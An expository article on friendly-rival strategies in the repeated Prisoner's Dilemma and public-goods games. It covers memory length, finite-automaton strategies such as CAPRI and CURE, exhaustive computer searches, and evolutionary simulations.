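The later paper *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2021) constructs a friendly rival with a memory of 2n − 1 rounds for any number of players n. After a slip, each player compares how often everyone has defected since the last round of full cooperation. Those who have defected least keep defecting until the numbers are equal, while those who have defected most cooperate. For three players, the earlier paper had already found friendly rivals with a memory of only three rounds, the fewest possible. For four players, the two results put the minimum between four and seven rounds.

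### What a longer memory can't do for the co-player

Press and Dyson proved that if Alice plays a fixed memory-one strategy, which depends only on the previous round, Bob gains nothing by remembering more than one round. For any longer-memory strategy he might use, some memory-one strategy would give each player the same long-run average payoff as that strategy does.

The replacement is a forgetful Bob who cooperates after each of the four outcomes as often as the long-memory Bob does. Alice looks only at the last outcome, so she can't respond to the earlier history that the forgetful Bob ignores. Each outcome therefore remains as common as before, and the payoffs stay the same.

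For example, suppose Alice plays GTFT, which forgives a quarter of defections, while Bob repeats the cycle cooperate, cooperate, defect. Bob has to remember the last two rounds to follow this cycle. He earns an average of 0.75 in the round after he defects, 3 in the next round and 5 when he defects again, which averages about 2.92 a round. He can earn the same average while remembering only the last round if he always cooperates after defecting and tosses a coin after cooperating to decide whether to defect. He still defects in a third of rounds on average, and never twice in a row.

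The same reasoning works for a strategy that remembers m rounds. To test whether a non-random memory-m strategy is a rival, Yi and colleagues therefore check it only against non-random memory-m co-players. If none of these can trap Alice in a repeating sequence of moves that leaves her behind, no other co-player can either, so the no-loss guarantee for a rival with a short memory holds even against very sophisticated co-players.

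But the theorem assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed and that Bob has already found the best reply to it. If he doesn't know whom he is facing, he may need a longer record of play to find out. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, found that longer-memory strategies could outperform memory-one strategies when a player faced several opponents.

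Memory can still help players cooperate, because the theorem reduces Bob's memory only to the length of Alice's. If both remember two rounds, the theorem doesn't let either drop the second. The Bob with the shorter memory also matches the original only against this particular Alice, and two copies of him may do much worse together. Friendly rivals need their second round of memory to cooperate with their own copies, not to gain an advantage over other players.

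Memory can help a pair of players and still put the one with more of it at a disadvantage. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of players who kept trying random new strategies and usually adopted those that earned more. Cooperating cost a player 0.2 and gave the co-player 1, so each would have earned 0.8 if both had always cooperated. Two players who could respond only to each other's last move averaged 0.38, while two with the full range of memory-one strategies averaged 0.48. When one of each kind met, the memory-one player averaged 0.38 and the simpler player 0.40. Schmid and colleagues explain that when cooperation is costly, a player with fewer strategies to choose from finds defection sooner.

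### Strategies that ignore their own moves

A simpler kind of strategy, which Glynatsi and colleagues call reactive-n, depends only on the co-player's last n moves. They worked out which of these strategies are partners, mainly for the donation game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the co-player a larger benefit b.

Against a reactive-n strategy, Bob always has a best reply that ignores Alice's moves and repeats a fixed cycle of his own. For n = 2, there are only 16 non-random rules of this kind to check, and in the donation game just two of them matter. If Bob always defects, he earns b times Alice's probability of cooperating after two defections. If he alternates, he receives b in some rounds and pays c in every second round. Neither earns him more than full cooperation would as long as

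p_DD ≤ 1 − c/b and p_CD + p_DC ≤ 2 − c/b,

where the letters now stand for Bob's last two moves. Alice must also cooperate whenever he has cooperated twice. If the cost is half the benefit, she can forgive two defections half the time and a single defection three quarters of the time.

If Alice looks only at how many of Bob's last n moves were defections, then for every n, each defection lowers her maximum allowed probability of cooperating by c/(nb). Partners of this kind therefore exist for every memory length.

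No reactive strategy can be a friendly rival once players make mistakes. Suppose Alice and Bob play the same reactive rival strategy and are cooperating when Alice defects by mistake, and suppose they are certain to return to full cooperation. Bob has followed his strategy throughout, so by the time they recover he must have defected at least as often as Alice. Otherwise, a co-player could beat him by repeating her moves forever. Alice has also followed her strategy since her mistake, and it responds only to Bob's moves. By the same reasoning, she must have defected at least as often as Bob, even without counting the mistake. Counting it, she has defected more often than Bob, which is a contradiction. If the strategy randomises, the same comparison holds on average.

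Recovery therefore can't be certain, whatever n is. Two reactive rivals also stay in mutual defection until one of them makes a mistake, so they fail to cooperate for a lasting share of the match. To repair a mistake without becoming exploitable, Alice has to take her own moves into account.

### Keeping a running count

*Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies a strategy called CURE, in which Alice remembers only one number, Bob's defections so far minus her own. She cooperates as long as this number is no higher than her tolerance, Δ.

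No fixed window of past rounds can replace the count. If Δ is 1, Alice forgives Bob's first defection but retaliates if he defects again, even a million rounds later.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the count is Bob's lead divided by 5, so if nobody makes mistakes, he can never be more than 5(Δ + 1) points ahead. Li and colleagues also proved that if Bob makes mistakes as often as Alice, the two players' long-run averages are equal at any error rate, whatever strategy he uses. A constant defector who never made mistakes would gain 5 points each time Alice made one.

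One player's lead in total points can grow even when the averages are equal. When Bob always defects, his slips and Alice's move the count up and down at random, but she cooperates again to keep it from falling below her tolerance. Bob's lead tends to grow with the square root of the number of rounds. With a 1 per cent error rate, it is roughly 60 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.006 points a round.

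With Δ = 1 and the same error rate, Li and colleagues' formula gives a cooperation rate of 98.7 per cent for two CURE players, compared with 50 per cent for two TFT players. Each CURE player's count is the other's with the sign reversed, so they never intend to defect in the same round and can't get stuck in mutual defection. As errors become rare, their cooperation rate approaches 100 per cent, which makes CURE a friendly rival.

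CURE does not cooperate as well with every friendly strategy. When it plays WSLS with errors, all four outcomes are equally common.

The count can grow without limit, so a finite automaton can't store it exactly. Counting only recent rounds keeps the count bounded but breaks the no-loss guarantee. If Alice counts defections in the last 100 rounds and tolerates one, Bob can defect once every 100 rounds and never face retaliation.

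Capping the count works much better. Let Δ be 0, and let the count run only from −1 to 1. Alice then needs three states. The state stays the same whenever both players make the same move, and otherwise changes as follows:

| State | Alice's intended move | Next state if she alone cooperates | Next state if she alone defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Cooperate | Bob owes | Alice owes |
| Bob owes | Defect | Bob owes | Even |
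| Alice owes | Cooperate | Even | Alice owes |

As long as Alice doesn't slip, the cap never discards anything, because she defects when Bob owes and cooperates when she owes. Bob can gain at most 10 points on her, even if play starts in the state where she owes. If both players use this three-state machine and Bob slips while they are cooperating, Alice defects once while he cooperates, and they are even again. The machine is therefore a friendly rival that copes with errors.

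Two states are not enough for Alice to both withstand AllD and restore cooperation with a copy of herself after a mistake. She would need one state for cooperating and one for defecting. To withstand AllD, she must start defecting when Bob exploits her and continue while both defect. Suppose Bob is her copy and defects by accident. If the slip also puts him in the defecting state, both defect until someone slips again. If he stays in the cooperating state, she exploits him in the next round and he then starts defecting. By then she is either cooperating again, and they take turns exploiting each other like two TFT players, or still defecting, and they are stuck in mutual defection.

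The number of states and the length of the window are very different measures. No finite window is enough for the three-state machine, because if Bob never collects what Alice owes him, she stays in debt forever. The same is true of contrite tit-for-tat. Conversely, a strategy that looks back only two rounds may need up to 16 states.

Capping the count means the machine can keep falling behind unless errors are vanishingly rare. If Bob owes and Alice cooperates by accident while he defects, she falls another 5 points behind but the state stays the same. AllD therefore gains about 5e points a round on the three-state machine, where e is the error rate, or 0.05 points when e is 1 per cent. If the count can go up to 10, the loss is about a tenth as large. Both losses approach zero as errors become rarer.

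Long memories also cope worse with misunderstandings. If Alice mistakes Bob's cooperation for defection, two players who remember only m rounds will have the same record again m rounds later, as Yi and colleagues note. Two CURE players' counts, by contrast, remain inconsistent. With Δ = 1, three such misreadings ensure that at least one of them wants to retaliate in every round, until someone misreads a defection as cooperation.

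*A successful strategy for iterated Prisoner's dilemma with any number of channels* (Cao, Shi and colleagues) uses the difference in total defections when players play several Prisoner's Dilemmas at once. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) instead proposes a tally of how often the two players' moves have matched, which leads to cooperation when it is above a threshold. A mismatch counts the same whichever player defected, so this tally can't show who is ahead and doesn't provide a no-loss guarantee by itself.

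### When states are costly or scarce

Three states is a small number, but even a slight preference for fewer states can undermine a friendly rival's punishments. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), the economist Ariel Rubinstein let players choose machines to play for them. Each player prefers the machine with the higher average payoff and, if two machines earn the same, the one with fewer states.

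Two TFT players never use their defecting state if nobody makes mistakes, so neither has a reason to keep it when extra states are a disadvantage. Bob can drop it and play AllC, which has only one state and still earns 3 a round. But the threat of punishment kept Alice cooperating, and without it she can switch to AllD and earn 5.

Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein extended the analysis in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1988). Cooperation can survive if the players use their punishments before they start cooperating. For example, if both players use WSLS, which needs two states, but start by defecting, they cooperate from the second round on. If the reward for mutual cooperation is 3.1 instead of 3, neither player can gain by switching to another machine. AllC would earn nothing against this version of WSLS, and AllD would average only 3. But AllD still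 outscores this version, so it is not a rival strategy.

Deterministic friendly rivals can't protect their punishments in this way when nobody makes mistakes. Against AllD, a rival must eventually reach a state from which it keeps defecting for as long as the co-player does. Two copies of the rival always make the same moves, so if they reached that state, both would defect for ever. Copies that end up cooperating therefore never reach it, and each player would benefit from a smaller automaton without it.

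When players make errors, the punishing state is used, but only about as often as the errors occur. Once errors are rare enough, any fixed payoff deduction per state exceeds what the punishing state can earn. For CURE, punishing brings no gain even without that deduction, since Li and colleagues found that when players make mistakes, AllC earns slightly more against CURE than CURE does against itself. These results weaken the case that self-interested players would keep a friendly rival strategy, but the strategy's guarantee still holds for any player who does.

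Limiting the number of states can instead help cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) that this reasoning can fail for small machines. If a match lasts N rounds and each machine has at least two but fewer than N states, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium.

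To cooperate until the last round and then defect, a machine needs N states to count all N rounds. A machine with one state fewer can start defecting a round early, but with Axelrod's payoffs it gets 5 and 1 in the last two rounds, the same total as the 3 and 3 it would get by cooperating. Neyman's result supports cooperation but not the no-loss guarantee, because AllD needs only one state and still finishes 5 points ahead of TFT.

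Elchanan Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) proves that in a repeated zero-sum game, a larger machine gains no lasting advantage over a smaller one unless its number of states grows exponentially with the smaller machine's size. The player with the smaller machine can pick it at random before the match, for example by choosing a long sequence of moves for it to repeat. The larger machine then has to distinguish between a huge number of possible sequences to work out which one it faces.

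In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even an exponentially larger machine gains no advantage over a rival. Defection is safe in the payoff-difference game without any randomness, so a rival can be completely predictable and still never lose. Rock-paper-scissors has no such move. A small machine that doesn't randomise eventually repeats itself, and a co-player with enough states to learn the pattern can win every round from then on.

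## Exhaustive searches: which strategies pass both tests

A player who uses the three-state machine may have to remember a debt forever. If Alice can look back only a fixed number of rounds, she has a finite number of strategies, and a computer can check them all. Yi and colleagues did this for two rounds of memory, and Murase and Baek later did it for three. A program can test each strategy on its own by treating it as a graph, so it doesn't have to play every strategy against every other, which would take far too long.

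### Looking for a losing cycle

Each node of the graph is a recent history. Two arrows lead out of it, one for each move Bob can make next, because Alice's strategy fixes her next move. TFT depends only on the previous round, so its graph fits into a small table. Alice's move comes first in each pair.

| Last round | Alice's next move | Next node if Bob cooperates | Next node if Bob defects |
|---|---|---|---|
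| CC | C | CC | CD |
| CD | D | DC | DD |
| DC | C | CC | CD |
| DD | D | DC | DD |

Bob exploits Alice at CD, which counts as −1, and she exploits him at DC, which counts as +1. The other two nodes count as 0. A long match has to revisit nodes, so Bob can keep gaining on Alice only if the graph contains a cycle with a negative total, where he exploits her more often than she exploits him. If there is no such cycle, her strategy is a rival.

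Without passing through any node twice, Bob can go round TFT's graph in six ways:

- stay at CC
- stay at DD
- alternate between CD and DC
- CC, CD, DC and back to CC
- CD, DD, DC and back to CD
- CC, CD, DD, DC and back to CC

The first two cycles contain neither CD nor DC, and the other four contain each once, so all six add up to zero. Longer cycles are combinations of these, so TFT passes. WSLS fails because against AllD it alternates between DD and CD, a cycle that adds up to −1.

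The graph also limits how far Alice can fall behind. If we cut every completed cycle out of a match, the remaining rounds visit no node twice, so Bob can exploit her in them at most once for each history that ends in CD. With one round of memory there is one such history, which gives TFT's limit of 5 points. With two rounds there are four, and with three there are 16, so a rival with three rounds of memory can never be more than 80 points behind. The limit holds from any starting history, so these rivals also meet the condition on opening moves in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*.

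A graph with 64 nodes has too many cycles to list, so Murase and Baek use the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the lowest-scoring route between every pair of nodes. A strategy fails if any route from a node back to itself scores below zero.

### Adding mistakes one at a time

To test efficiency, the program lets two copies of the strategy play each other. If neither copy slips, each history leads to exactly one next history, so play always ends in a loop. Efficiency depends on which loop takes up nearly all the rounds when slips are rare.

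Murase and Baek's method answers this without choosing an error rate:

1. The program first assumes that nobody slips. If every history leads to full cooperation, the strategy is efficient. WSLS passes at this step.
2. Otherwise, the program adds the single slips that can happen in each loop. The strategy fails if one slip can take the players out of full cooperation to a place from which they can't return without another slip. It passes if full cooperation survives every single slip and the players can get back to it from everywhere else with at most one.
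3. If neither is true, the program adds a second slip, then a third, until it reaches a verdict.

TFT and Grim trigger both fail at the second step. One of the friendly rivals with three rounds of memory passes only at the third step. Two copies of it need three slips to fall from full cooperation into mutual defection, but only two to return. If one move in a thousand goes wrong, the breakdown happens on the order of once in a billion rounds and the recovery once in a million.

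In a later study of evolving populations, *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) used a simpler numerical check. They counted a strategy as efficient if two copies of it cooperated in more than 99 per cent of rounds when one move in 10,000 went wrong. This check agreed with the earlier method on the strategies they compared.

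The searches also apply a third test, distinguishability, which requires a strategy to earn strictly more than AllC when the two play each other with rare errors. A strategy can be a friendly rival without passing this test. The test matters because unconditional cooperators can spread by chance in a population that can't distinguish them from its own members, until defectors can exploit them. TFT fails because it always returns to cooperating with AllC.

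### Two rounds of memory: eight friendly rivals

Of the 65,536 non-random strategies with two rounds of memory, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are rivals. If the two properties were unrelated, about 250 strategies would have both. Only eight do, and four of those also pass the third test.

Yi and colleagues found these four, which differ only in how they respond after both players defect by mistake in the same round. They chose the one that also recovers from this double mistake and named it TFT-ATFT. ATFT stands for anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the co-player's last move. Alice normally plays TFT, but if she defects by mistake while both are cooperating, she switches to ATFT. She goes back to TFT once both have cooperated again, or once Bob has defected twice in a row while she cooperated.

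Here is how two TFT-ATFT players repair a slip by Alice:

| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (slip) | C | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | C | C | 3 | 3 |

Bob plays TFT throughout. Alice defects in round 2 because Bob cooperated in round 1, and cooperates in rounds 3 and 4 because he defected in rounds 2 and 3. By round 4 they are even, and each has 3 points fewer than they would have had without the slip.

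After defecting by accident, Alice defects again on purpose. If she went straight back to cooperating, Bob would retaliate in round 2, and her record of the last two rounds would show that she defected and then cooperated while he cooperated and then defected. She would see the same record if Bob were taking turns with her at exploitation, and then she has to defect to avoid falling behind. The second defection instead takes the players through histories that never come up in ordinary TFT play, and in those histories she is free to cooperate.

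Bob can't start this repair himself, because only a slip by Alice can produce the history it begins from. If she slips, the most he can do is keep defecting and exploit her for two rounds before she returns to TFT.

If Bob is an unconditional cooperator, he never retaliates, so once Alice defects by mistake, she keeps defecting until one of them makes another mistake. Either player's mistake can end the exploitation but only hers can start it, so when errors are rare, she exploits him for about a third of the match. She averages about 3.67 and he averages 2. The four friendly rivals that fail the third test cooperate again if Bob doesn't retaliate after the second defection, so they never exploit him for long.

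Alice can remember her co-player's moves further back than her own, or the reverse. Murase and Baek's 2023 study counted the two memory lengths separately and found friendly rivals only when they add up to at least four rounds. Friendly rivals are more common among strategies that remember more of the co-player's moves than of their own.

### Three rounds of memory: seven trillion

With three rounds of memory, there are 64 possible histories and about 1.84 × 10^19 strategies, too many to check one by one. Murase and Baek's program instead filled in a strategy's moves one history at a time and applied the tests to the unfinished strategy. If the moves chosen so far contained a losing cycle, the program discarded every strategy that shared them.

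A single move can be enough to rule out a strategy. Suppose Alice has cooperated for three rounds while Bob has defected in all of them. If she cooperates again under her strategy and Bob defects again, she is back at the same history and has lost another 5 points. Checking this one move removes half of all strategies. The program began with the histories in which Bob had just exploited Alice, because those are the most likely to be part of a losing cycle. It also alternated between the two main tests, because an enormous number of strategies pass either one alone.

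The search ran on the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, and found 7,018,265,885,034 friendly rivals. Of these, 4,261,844,305,281 also pass the third test. There are far more friendly rivals than the eight found for two rounds, but they are a much smaller share of all strategies, at about one in 2.6 million compared with one in 8,192.

The strategies that pass all three tests agree on only four of their 64 moves. They cooperate after three rounds of mutual cooperation, and they defect in three situations where Bob has defected three times in a row. Murase and Baek counted 839 different ways in which two copies can recover from a single slip. In the most common one, which 21.3 per cent of the strategies use, the other player defects once while the player who slipped cooperates, and then both cooperate. No recovery can be faster, because a rival has to retaliate at least once. Another 10.3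 per cent use TFT-ATFT's slower pattern, and in one of the paper's examples recovery takes about a dozen rounds.

The fastest recovery requires three rounds of memory, and many of the strategies that recover this way have little in common with TFT. Yi and colleagues had expected the third round to make little difference, since TFT-ATFT depends mainly on the co-player's last move.

### CAPRI

Murase and Baek picked out one strategy with the fastest recovery because they could describe it in five rules. Its name, CAPRI, comes from their initials, with the I standing for "in all other cases":

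1. Cooperate if both players have been cooperating.
2. Accept punishment if you defected by mistake, and keep cooperating.
3. Punish a co-player who defects from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again if they accepted it.
4. Recover cooperation if either of you cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

Murase and Baek give the exact histories to which each rule applies. CAPRI cooperates after only 14 of the 64 histories, and it defects unless a rule specifically prescribes cooperation.

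Merging histories that lead to the same future moves leaves only seven states. In the table, the number after "Guard" is how many of the latest rounds in a row both players defected, with 2 meaning two or more.

| State | Alice's move | Next state if Bob cooperates | Next state if Bob defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | C | Trust | Punish |
| Punish | D | Trial | Guard 1 |
| Trial | C | Trust | Guard 0 |
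| Guard 0 | D | Guard 0 | Guard 1 |
| Guard 1 | D | Guard 0 | Guard 2 |
| Guard 2 | D | Trial | Guard 2 |
| Apology | C | Guard 0 | Trial |

Alice starts in Trust and enters Apology only when she defects by mistake after a period of cooperation. The table leaves out her other possible mistakes, after which she has to choose her move based on the actual history of the last three rounds.

The table shows why CAPRI is a rival. Unless she slips, Alice cooperates only in Trust and Trial. If Bob exploits her in either state, she defects until she reaches Trial again, which requires a round in which he cooperates and she defects. That round cancels the 5 points he gained on her, so he can never be more than 5 points ahead, the same limit as for TFT.

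If Bob is another CAPRI player who defects by mistake, the two recover like this:

| Round | Alice's last three moves | Bob's last three moves | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CCC | CCC | C | D (slip) |
| 2 | CCC | CCD | D | C |
| 3 | CCD | CDC | C | C |
| 4 | CDC | DCC | C | C |
| 5 | DCC | CCC | C | C |

In round 2 Alice punishes Bob and he accepts it. They are even after that round, and each has lost 1 point because of the slip, compared with 3 for two TFT-ATFT players. In rounds 3 to 5 the defections are still in their memories, and both players cooperate under rules 2 and 3.

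CAPRI's rules would not work with only two rounds of memory. Bob could then exploit Alice by repeating these four moves:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | C | D | C | C |
| Bob | D | C | D | C |
| Alice's payoff | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Bob's payoff | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Bob defects, accepts his punishment and then defects again. In round 4 Alice remembers only that she defected in round 2 and he defected in round 3. That looks as if she had defected by mistake and he had punished her, so she accepts the punishment by cooperating. Bob averages 3.25 a round, more than he would get from full cooperation, while she averages 2. With a third round of memory, she would see that he had also defected in round 1, and under CAPRI she would defect.

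### Friendly rivals among other players

CAPRI exploits unconditional cooperators much more than TFT-ATFT does. If Alice defects by mistake against AllC, she cooperates once in Apology. AllC doesn't punish her, so she moves to Guard 0 and keeps defecting. One further mistake by either player isn't enough to make her cooperate again, so as errors become rare, she spends almost the whole match exploiting AllC and their average payoffs approach 5 and 0.

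Murase and Baek also tested CAPRI and TFT-ATFT against randomly chosen co-players with three rounds of memory, using a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. CAPRI scored strictly higher than most of them, while TFT-ATFT mostly tied. Murase and Baek describe CAPRI as closer to Grim trigger than to TFT, though unlike Grim it can return to cooperation.

Two different friendly rivals may not cooperate fully with each other. Suppose Alice plays CAPRI and Bob plays TFT-ATFT. If Alice slips, they return to cooperation. If Bob slips, he defects a second time, as his strategy requires after a mistake, but under CAPRI this doesn't count as accepting punishment. Alice keeps defecting while Bob cooperates for two rounds, and then both defect until one of them slips. Mutual defection starts only when Bob slips but ends when either player does, so it takes up about a third of a long match, and each player's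 payoff averages about 2.33 per round.

Neither player loses to the other in the long run, but they earn much less than two copies of either strategy would. Murase and Baek note that players therefore have to agree on the same kind of friendly rival. This problem doesn't arise with two rounds of memory, where the four strategies that pass all three tests cooperate fully with one another.

Friendly rivals also get different results against WSLS. TFT-ATFT ties with WSLS but does not reach full cooperation. One of Murase and Baek's other examples beats WSLS, and another cooperates with it fully.

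### Larger groups

TFT-ATFT doesn't extend to a public goods game with three players. If Alice defects by mistake and then accepts her punishment, Bob and Charlie each see the other defecting to punish her. A rival can't safely cooperate while someone else keeps defecting, so neither stops.

For the three-player game, Murase and Baek first searched strategies with two rounds of memory. Since Alice has no reason to treat Bob and Charlie differently, the number of histories falls from 64 to 40. The program began by assuming that one of the co-players always defects. Only 16 histories then matter, and of the 65,536 ways to respond to them, 48 are safe. That left about 805 million of the 1.1 × 10^12 strategies to test in full on a supercomputer.

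The search found 3,483,008 rivals, none of them efficient. Only 544 reached full cooperation in at least an eighth of rounds, and 256 of those also passed the third test. Murase and Baek turned each of these 256 into a friendly rival by adding a third round of memory and changing its move to cooperation in certain histories that follow two slips. They didn't search all of the roughly 5 × 10^86 strategies with three rounds of memory, so there may be many more friendly rivals.

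A three-player strategy with three rounds of memory has a table of 512 moves, which is hard to make sense of. When Murase and Baek merged equivalent histories, they got between 10 and 14 states for each strategy. They interpret some of these as trust, distrust of one co-player, apology and provocation. The simplest of the strategies repairs two slips in a row like this:

| Round | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
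|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D (slip) | C |
| 2 | D | C | C (slip) |
| 3 | D | C | C |
| 4 | C | D | D |
| 5 | C | C | C |

In round 2 both Alice and Charlie should punish Bob, but Charlie cooperates by mistake. He now looks to Alice like an unconditional cooperator, so she defects again in round 3 to see whether she can exploit the others. Both retaliate, she accepts the punishment, and all three go back to cooperating.

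For more than three players, Murase and Baek built CAPRI-n by reasoning instead of searching. This friendly rival applies CAPRI's five rules to a group of n players. It has a memory of 2n − 1 rounds and evens out the players' defections after a slip. If no round of full cooperation is left in memory, the player cooperates only when all but one of the group cooperated in the last round.

CAPRI-n needs this much memory because it has to survive n − 1 slips, and the worst case is a new slip each time the group is about to recover. With three players, it goes as follows:

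| Round | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | D (slip) | C | C |
| 2 | C | D | D |
| 3 | D (slip) | C | C |
| 4 | C | D | D |
| 5 | C | C | C |

The players have to count from round 0, five rounds back, to see in round 5 that everyone has defected equally often. Each additional slip means they have to count two rounds further back.

CAPRI-n also compares the players' total defections over its whole memory. If any two players' totals differ by n or more, it defects instead of trying to repair cooperation. It passes the third test because a CAPRI-n player who defects by mistake n times in a row against unconditional cooperators will go on defecting.

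Murase and Baek confirmed all three properties for two and three players with the graph tests. Those tests were not feasible for four players, so Murase and Baek ran simulations. With an error rate of one in 10,000 moves, groups of two, three and four cooperated fully in 99.9, 99.7 and 97.8 per cent of rounds respectively.

Larger groups recover from full defection very slowly, because all but one of the players must make an error in the same round. Even if one move in a hundred is an error, a group of four waits about 250,000 rounds on average for this to happen. Murase and Baek also warn that at any fixed error rate, full cooperation may break down more easily as the group grows, which could limit how many players the strategy can support.

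### What the searches assume

The tests require very little information about the payoffs. Whether a strategy is efficient depends only on the moves, and the test for losing cycles only compares how often each player exploits the other. The results therefore hold whenever T > S, R > P and 2R > T + S. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes the snowdrift game, where cooperating with a defector gives a higher payoff than mutual defection, and the stag hunt, where cooperating with a cooperator gives a higher payoff than exploiting one. A player can use CAPRI without knowing the exact payoffs, which are usually needed to calculate the probabilities for a zero-determinant strategy.

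The assumptions about errors are more demanding, because both properties hold exactly only as the error rate goes to zero. At a realistic rate, the rules that help two friendly rivals escape from mutual defection put Alice at a disadvantage against AllD. Under both CAPRI and TFT-ATFT, if she cooperates by mistake, she cooperates once more in case Bob responds. AllD gains 10 points from each slip, compared with 5 against TFT. With a 1 per cent error rate, she falls behind by about 0.1 points a round.

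The match also has to be long enough for later errors to undo the damage from earlier ones. If one move in a thousand is an error, two CAPRI players who fall into mutual defection stay there for about 500 rounds on average, so in a shorter match they might never get out.

Both players must also see each other's moves correctly. Yi and colleagues argue that TFT-ATFT can recover from a misreading too, but only if misreadings are much rarer than slips, since the players may need a slip to return to cooperation.

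The searches also assume that every round counts equally. If the game may instead end after any round, the friendly rivals they found can only come close to passing both tests.

All these counts are for games with two actions. With three actions and two rounds of memory, there would be 81 histories and about 4 × 10^38 strategies, far more than in the search that needed a supercomputer. The margins could also differ from one pair of actions to another, so a program could no longer find losing cycles just by counting exploited rounds.

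## Simulated evolution: whether selection finds these strategies

A search program can test a strategy directly for efficiency and rivalry, but evolution selects strategies only by their payoffs. A friendly rival has to turn up by chance among an enormous number of other strategies, earn enough for other players to copy it, and then survive the new strategies that keep appearing.

### How strategies spread by imitation

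In most simulations of this kind, strategies spread by imitation. Each of N players plays a long match against every other. One player, say Alice, then compares her average payoff with that of another player, Bob, and adopts his strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[σ × (her payoff − his payoff)]).

The number σ is the strength of selection. If it is zero, Alice copies Bob half the time, whatever their payoffs. If it is 0.2 and Bob earns 1 point a round more than she does, she copies him about 55 per cent of the time, so a worse strategy can still spread by luck.

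Occasionally a player switches to a random new strategy and becomes a mutant. Mutations are usually so rare in these models that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. The probability that it takes over is called its fixation probability. In a population of N players, a neutral mutant, which earns the same as everyone else, has a fixation probability of 1/N, because each player's strategy is equally likely to be the one that takes over.

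Murase and Baek call a strategy evolutionarily robust if, in a population of N, no mutant has a better than 1/N chance of replacing it. This standard, which they take from Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, is weaker than evolutionary stability, which requires every mutant to do worse than the residents while it is rare. Partners are robust in large populations, rivals in small ones, and friendly rivals in populations of any size.

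### Why no mutant has an edge

Suppose everyone plays the same friendly rival except for j mutants, who share some other strategy. Two friendly rivals earn R each, and two mutants earn m each. A mutant earns x against a friendly rival, which earns y. Because a friendly rival is a partner, x is at most R, and because it is also a rival, x is at most y. No strategy can average more than R against its own copy, so m is at most R too.

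Averaged over N − 1 matches, a friendly rival's lead over a mutant is

A(j) = [(N − j − 1)R + jy − (N − j)x − (j − 1)m] / (N − 1).

The number of mutants is exp[σA(j)] times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. From this, a standard formula gives the fixation probability ρ of a single mutant:

1/ρ = 1 + exp[σA(1)] + exp[σ(A(1) + A(2))] + … + exp[σ(A(1) + … + A(N − 1))].

The right side has N terms. To see how small they can be, add up the first i leads and replace y with x, which can only lower the total:

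A(1) + … + A(i) ≥ i / (2(N − 1)) × [2(N − i − 1)(R − x) + (i − 1)(R − m)].

Nothing on the right can be negative, so every exponent is at least zero and every term is at least 1. Therefore 1/ρ is at least N, so ρ is at most 1/N. Murase and Baek reach the same bound by averaging the exponents.

Mutants can still earn more than the friendly rivals once they are in the majority, if they cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. But they earn less while in the minority, and the two effects cancel exactly.

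A strategy that is only a partner or only a rival can be displaced at some population sizes. GTFT, a partner, is vulnerable in a population of two, where only the result of the one match matters. With Axelrod's payoffs, AllD earns 2 against GTFT's 0.75, and if the selection strength σ is 5, it takes over with a probability of 99.8 per cent. AllD, a rival, is vulnerable in larger populations. If one TFT player appears among 49 defectors and nobody makes mistakes, TFT never falls behind in the long run, and two TFT players who meet earn more than two defectors do. With σ at 0.2, TFT takes over about 6.7 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a neutral mutant.

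The proof requires errors to be vanishingly rare, since otherwise AllD earns slightly more than a friendly rival. It also doesn't rule out takeover by neutral mutants, each of which has a 1/N chance of replacing the friendly rival in a population of N. In a population of 50, that is one mutant in 50 on average, so over a long enough time some will succeed.

### Supplying a strategy and discovering one

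Murase and Baek tested this in simulations of the donation game, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. The population had 50 players, σ was 0.2 and one move in a thousand was an error. Mutants came from a grid of 121 reactive memory-one strategies. Each strategy has one probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperates and one after the co-player defects, both multiples of 0.1. Each run lasted until ten million mutants had appeared.

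With only these strategies available, partners were more common when the benefit was high, the population large and errors rare. Otherwise rivals did better. Murase and Baek then added friendly rivals by hand, giving each new mutant a 1 per cent chance of being one. TFT-ATFT came to make up a significant share of the population across a wide range of conditions. CAPRI, the friendly rival they had described in five rules, overwhelmed the other strategies in almost all of these conditions.

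The exceptions were populations of two and an error rate of one in 100,000. At that error rate, partners as a group were more common than CAPRI, but CAPRI was still the most common single strategy. It also did better than TFT-ATFT when both were available, since it outscores many co-players that TFT-ATFT only ties with.

CAPRI appeared as a mutant about 100,000 times in each run. This gave it no great advantage over any one competitor, because each strategy in the grid also made up nearly 1 per cent of the mutants. But if the mutants had been drawn at random from all non-random strategies with three rounds of memory, ten million of them would have included about four friendly rivals of any kind, and almost certainly not CAPRI. These simulations show that a friendly rival can spread once it appears, but they don't show that evolution would produce one.

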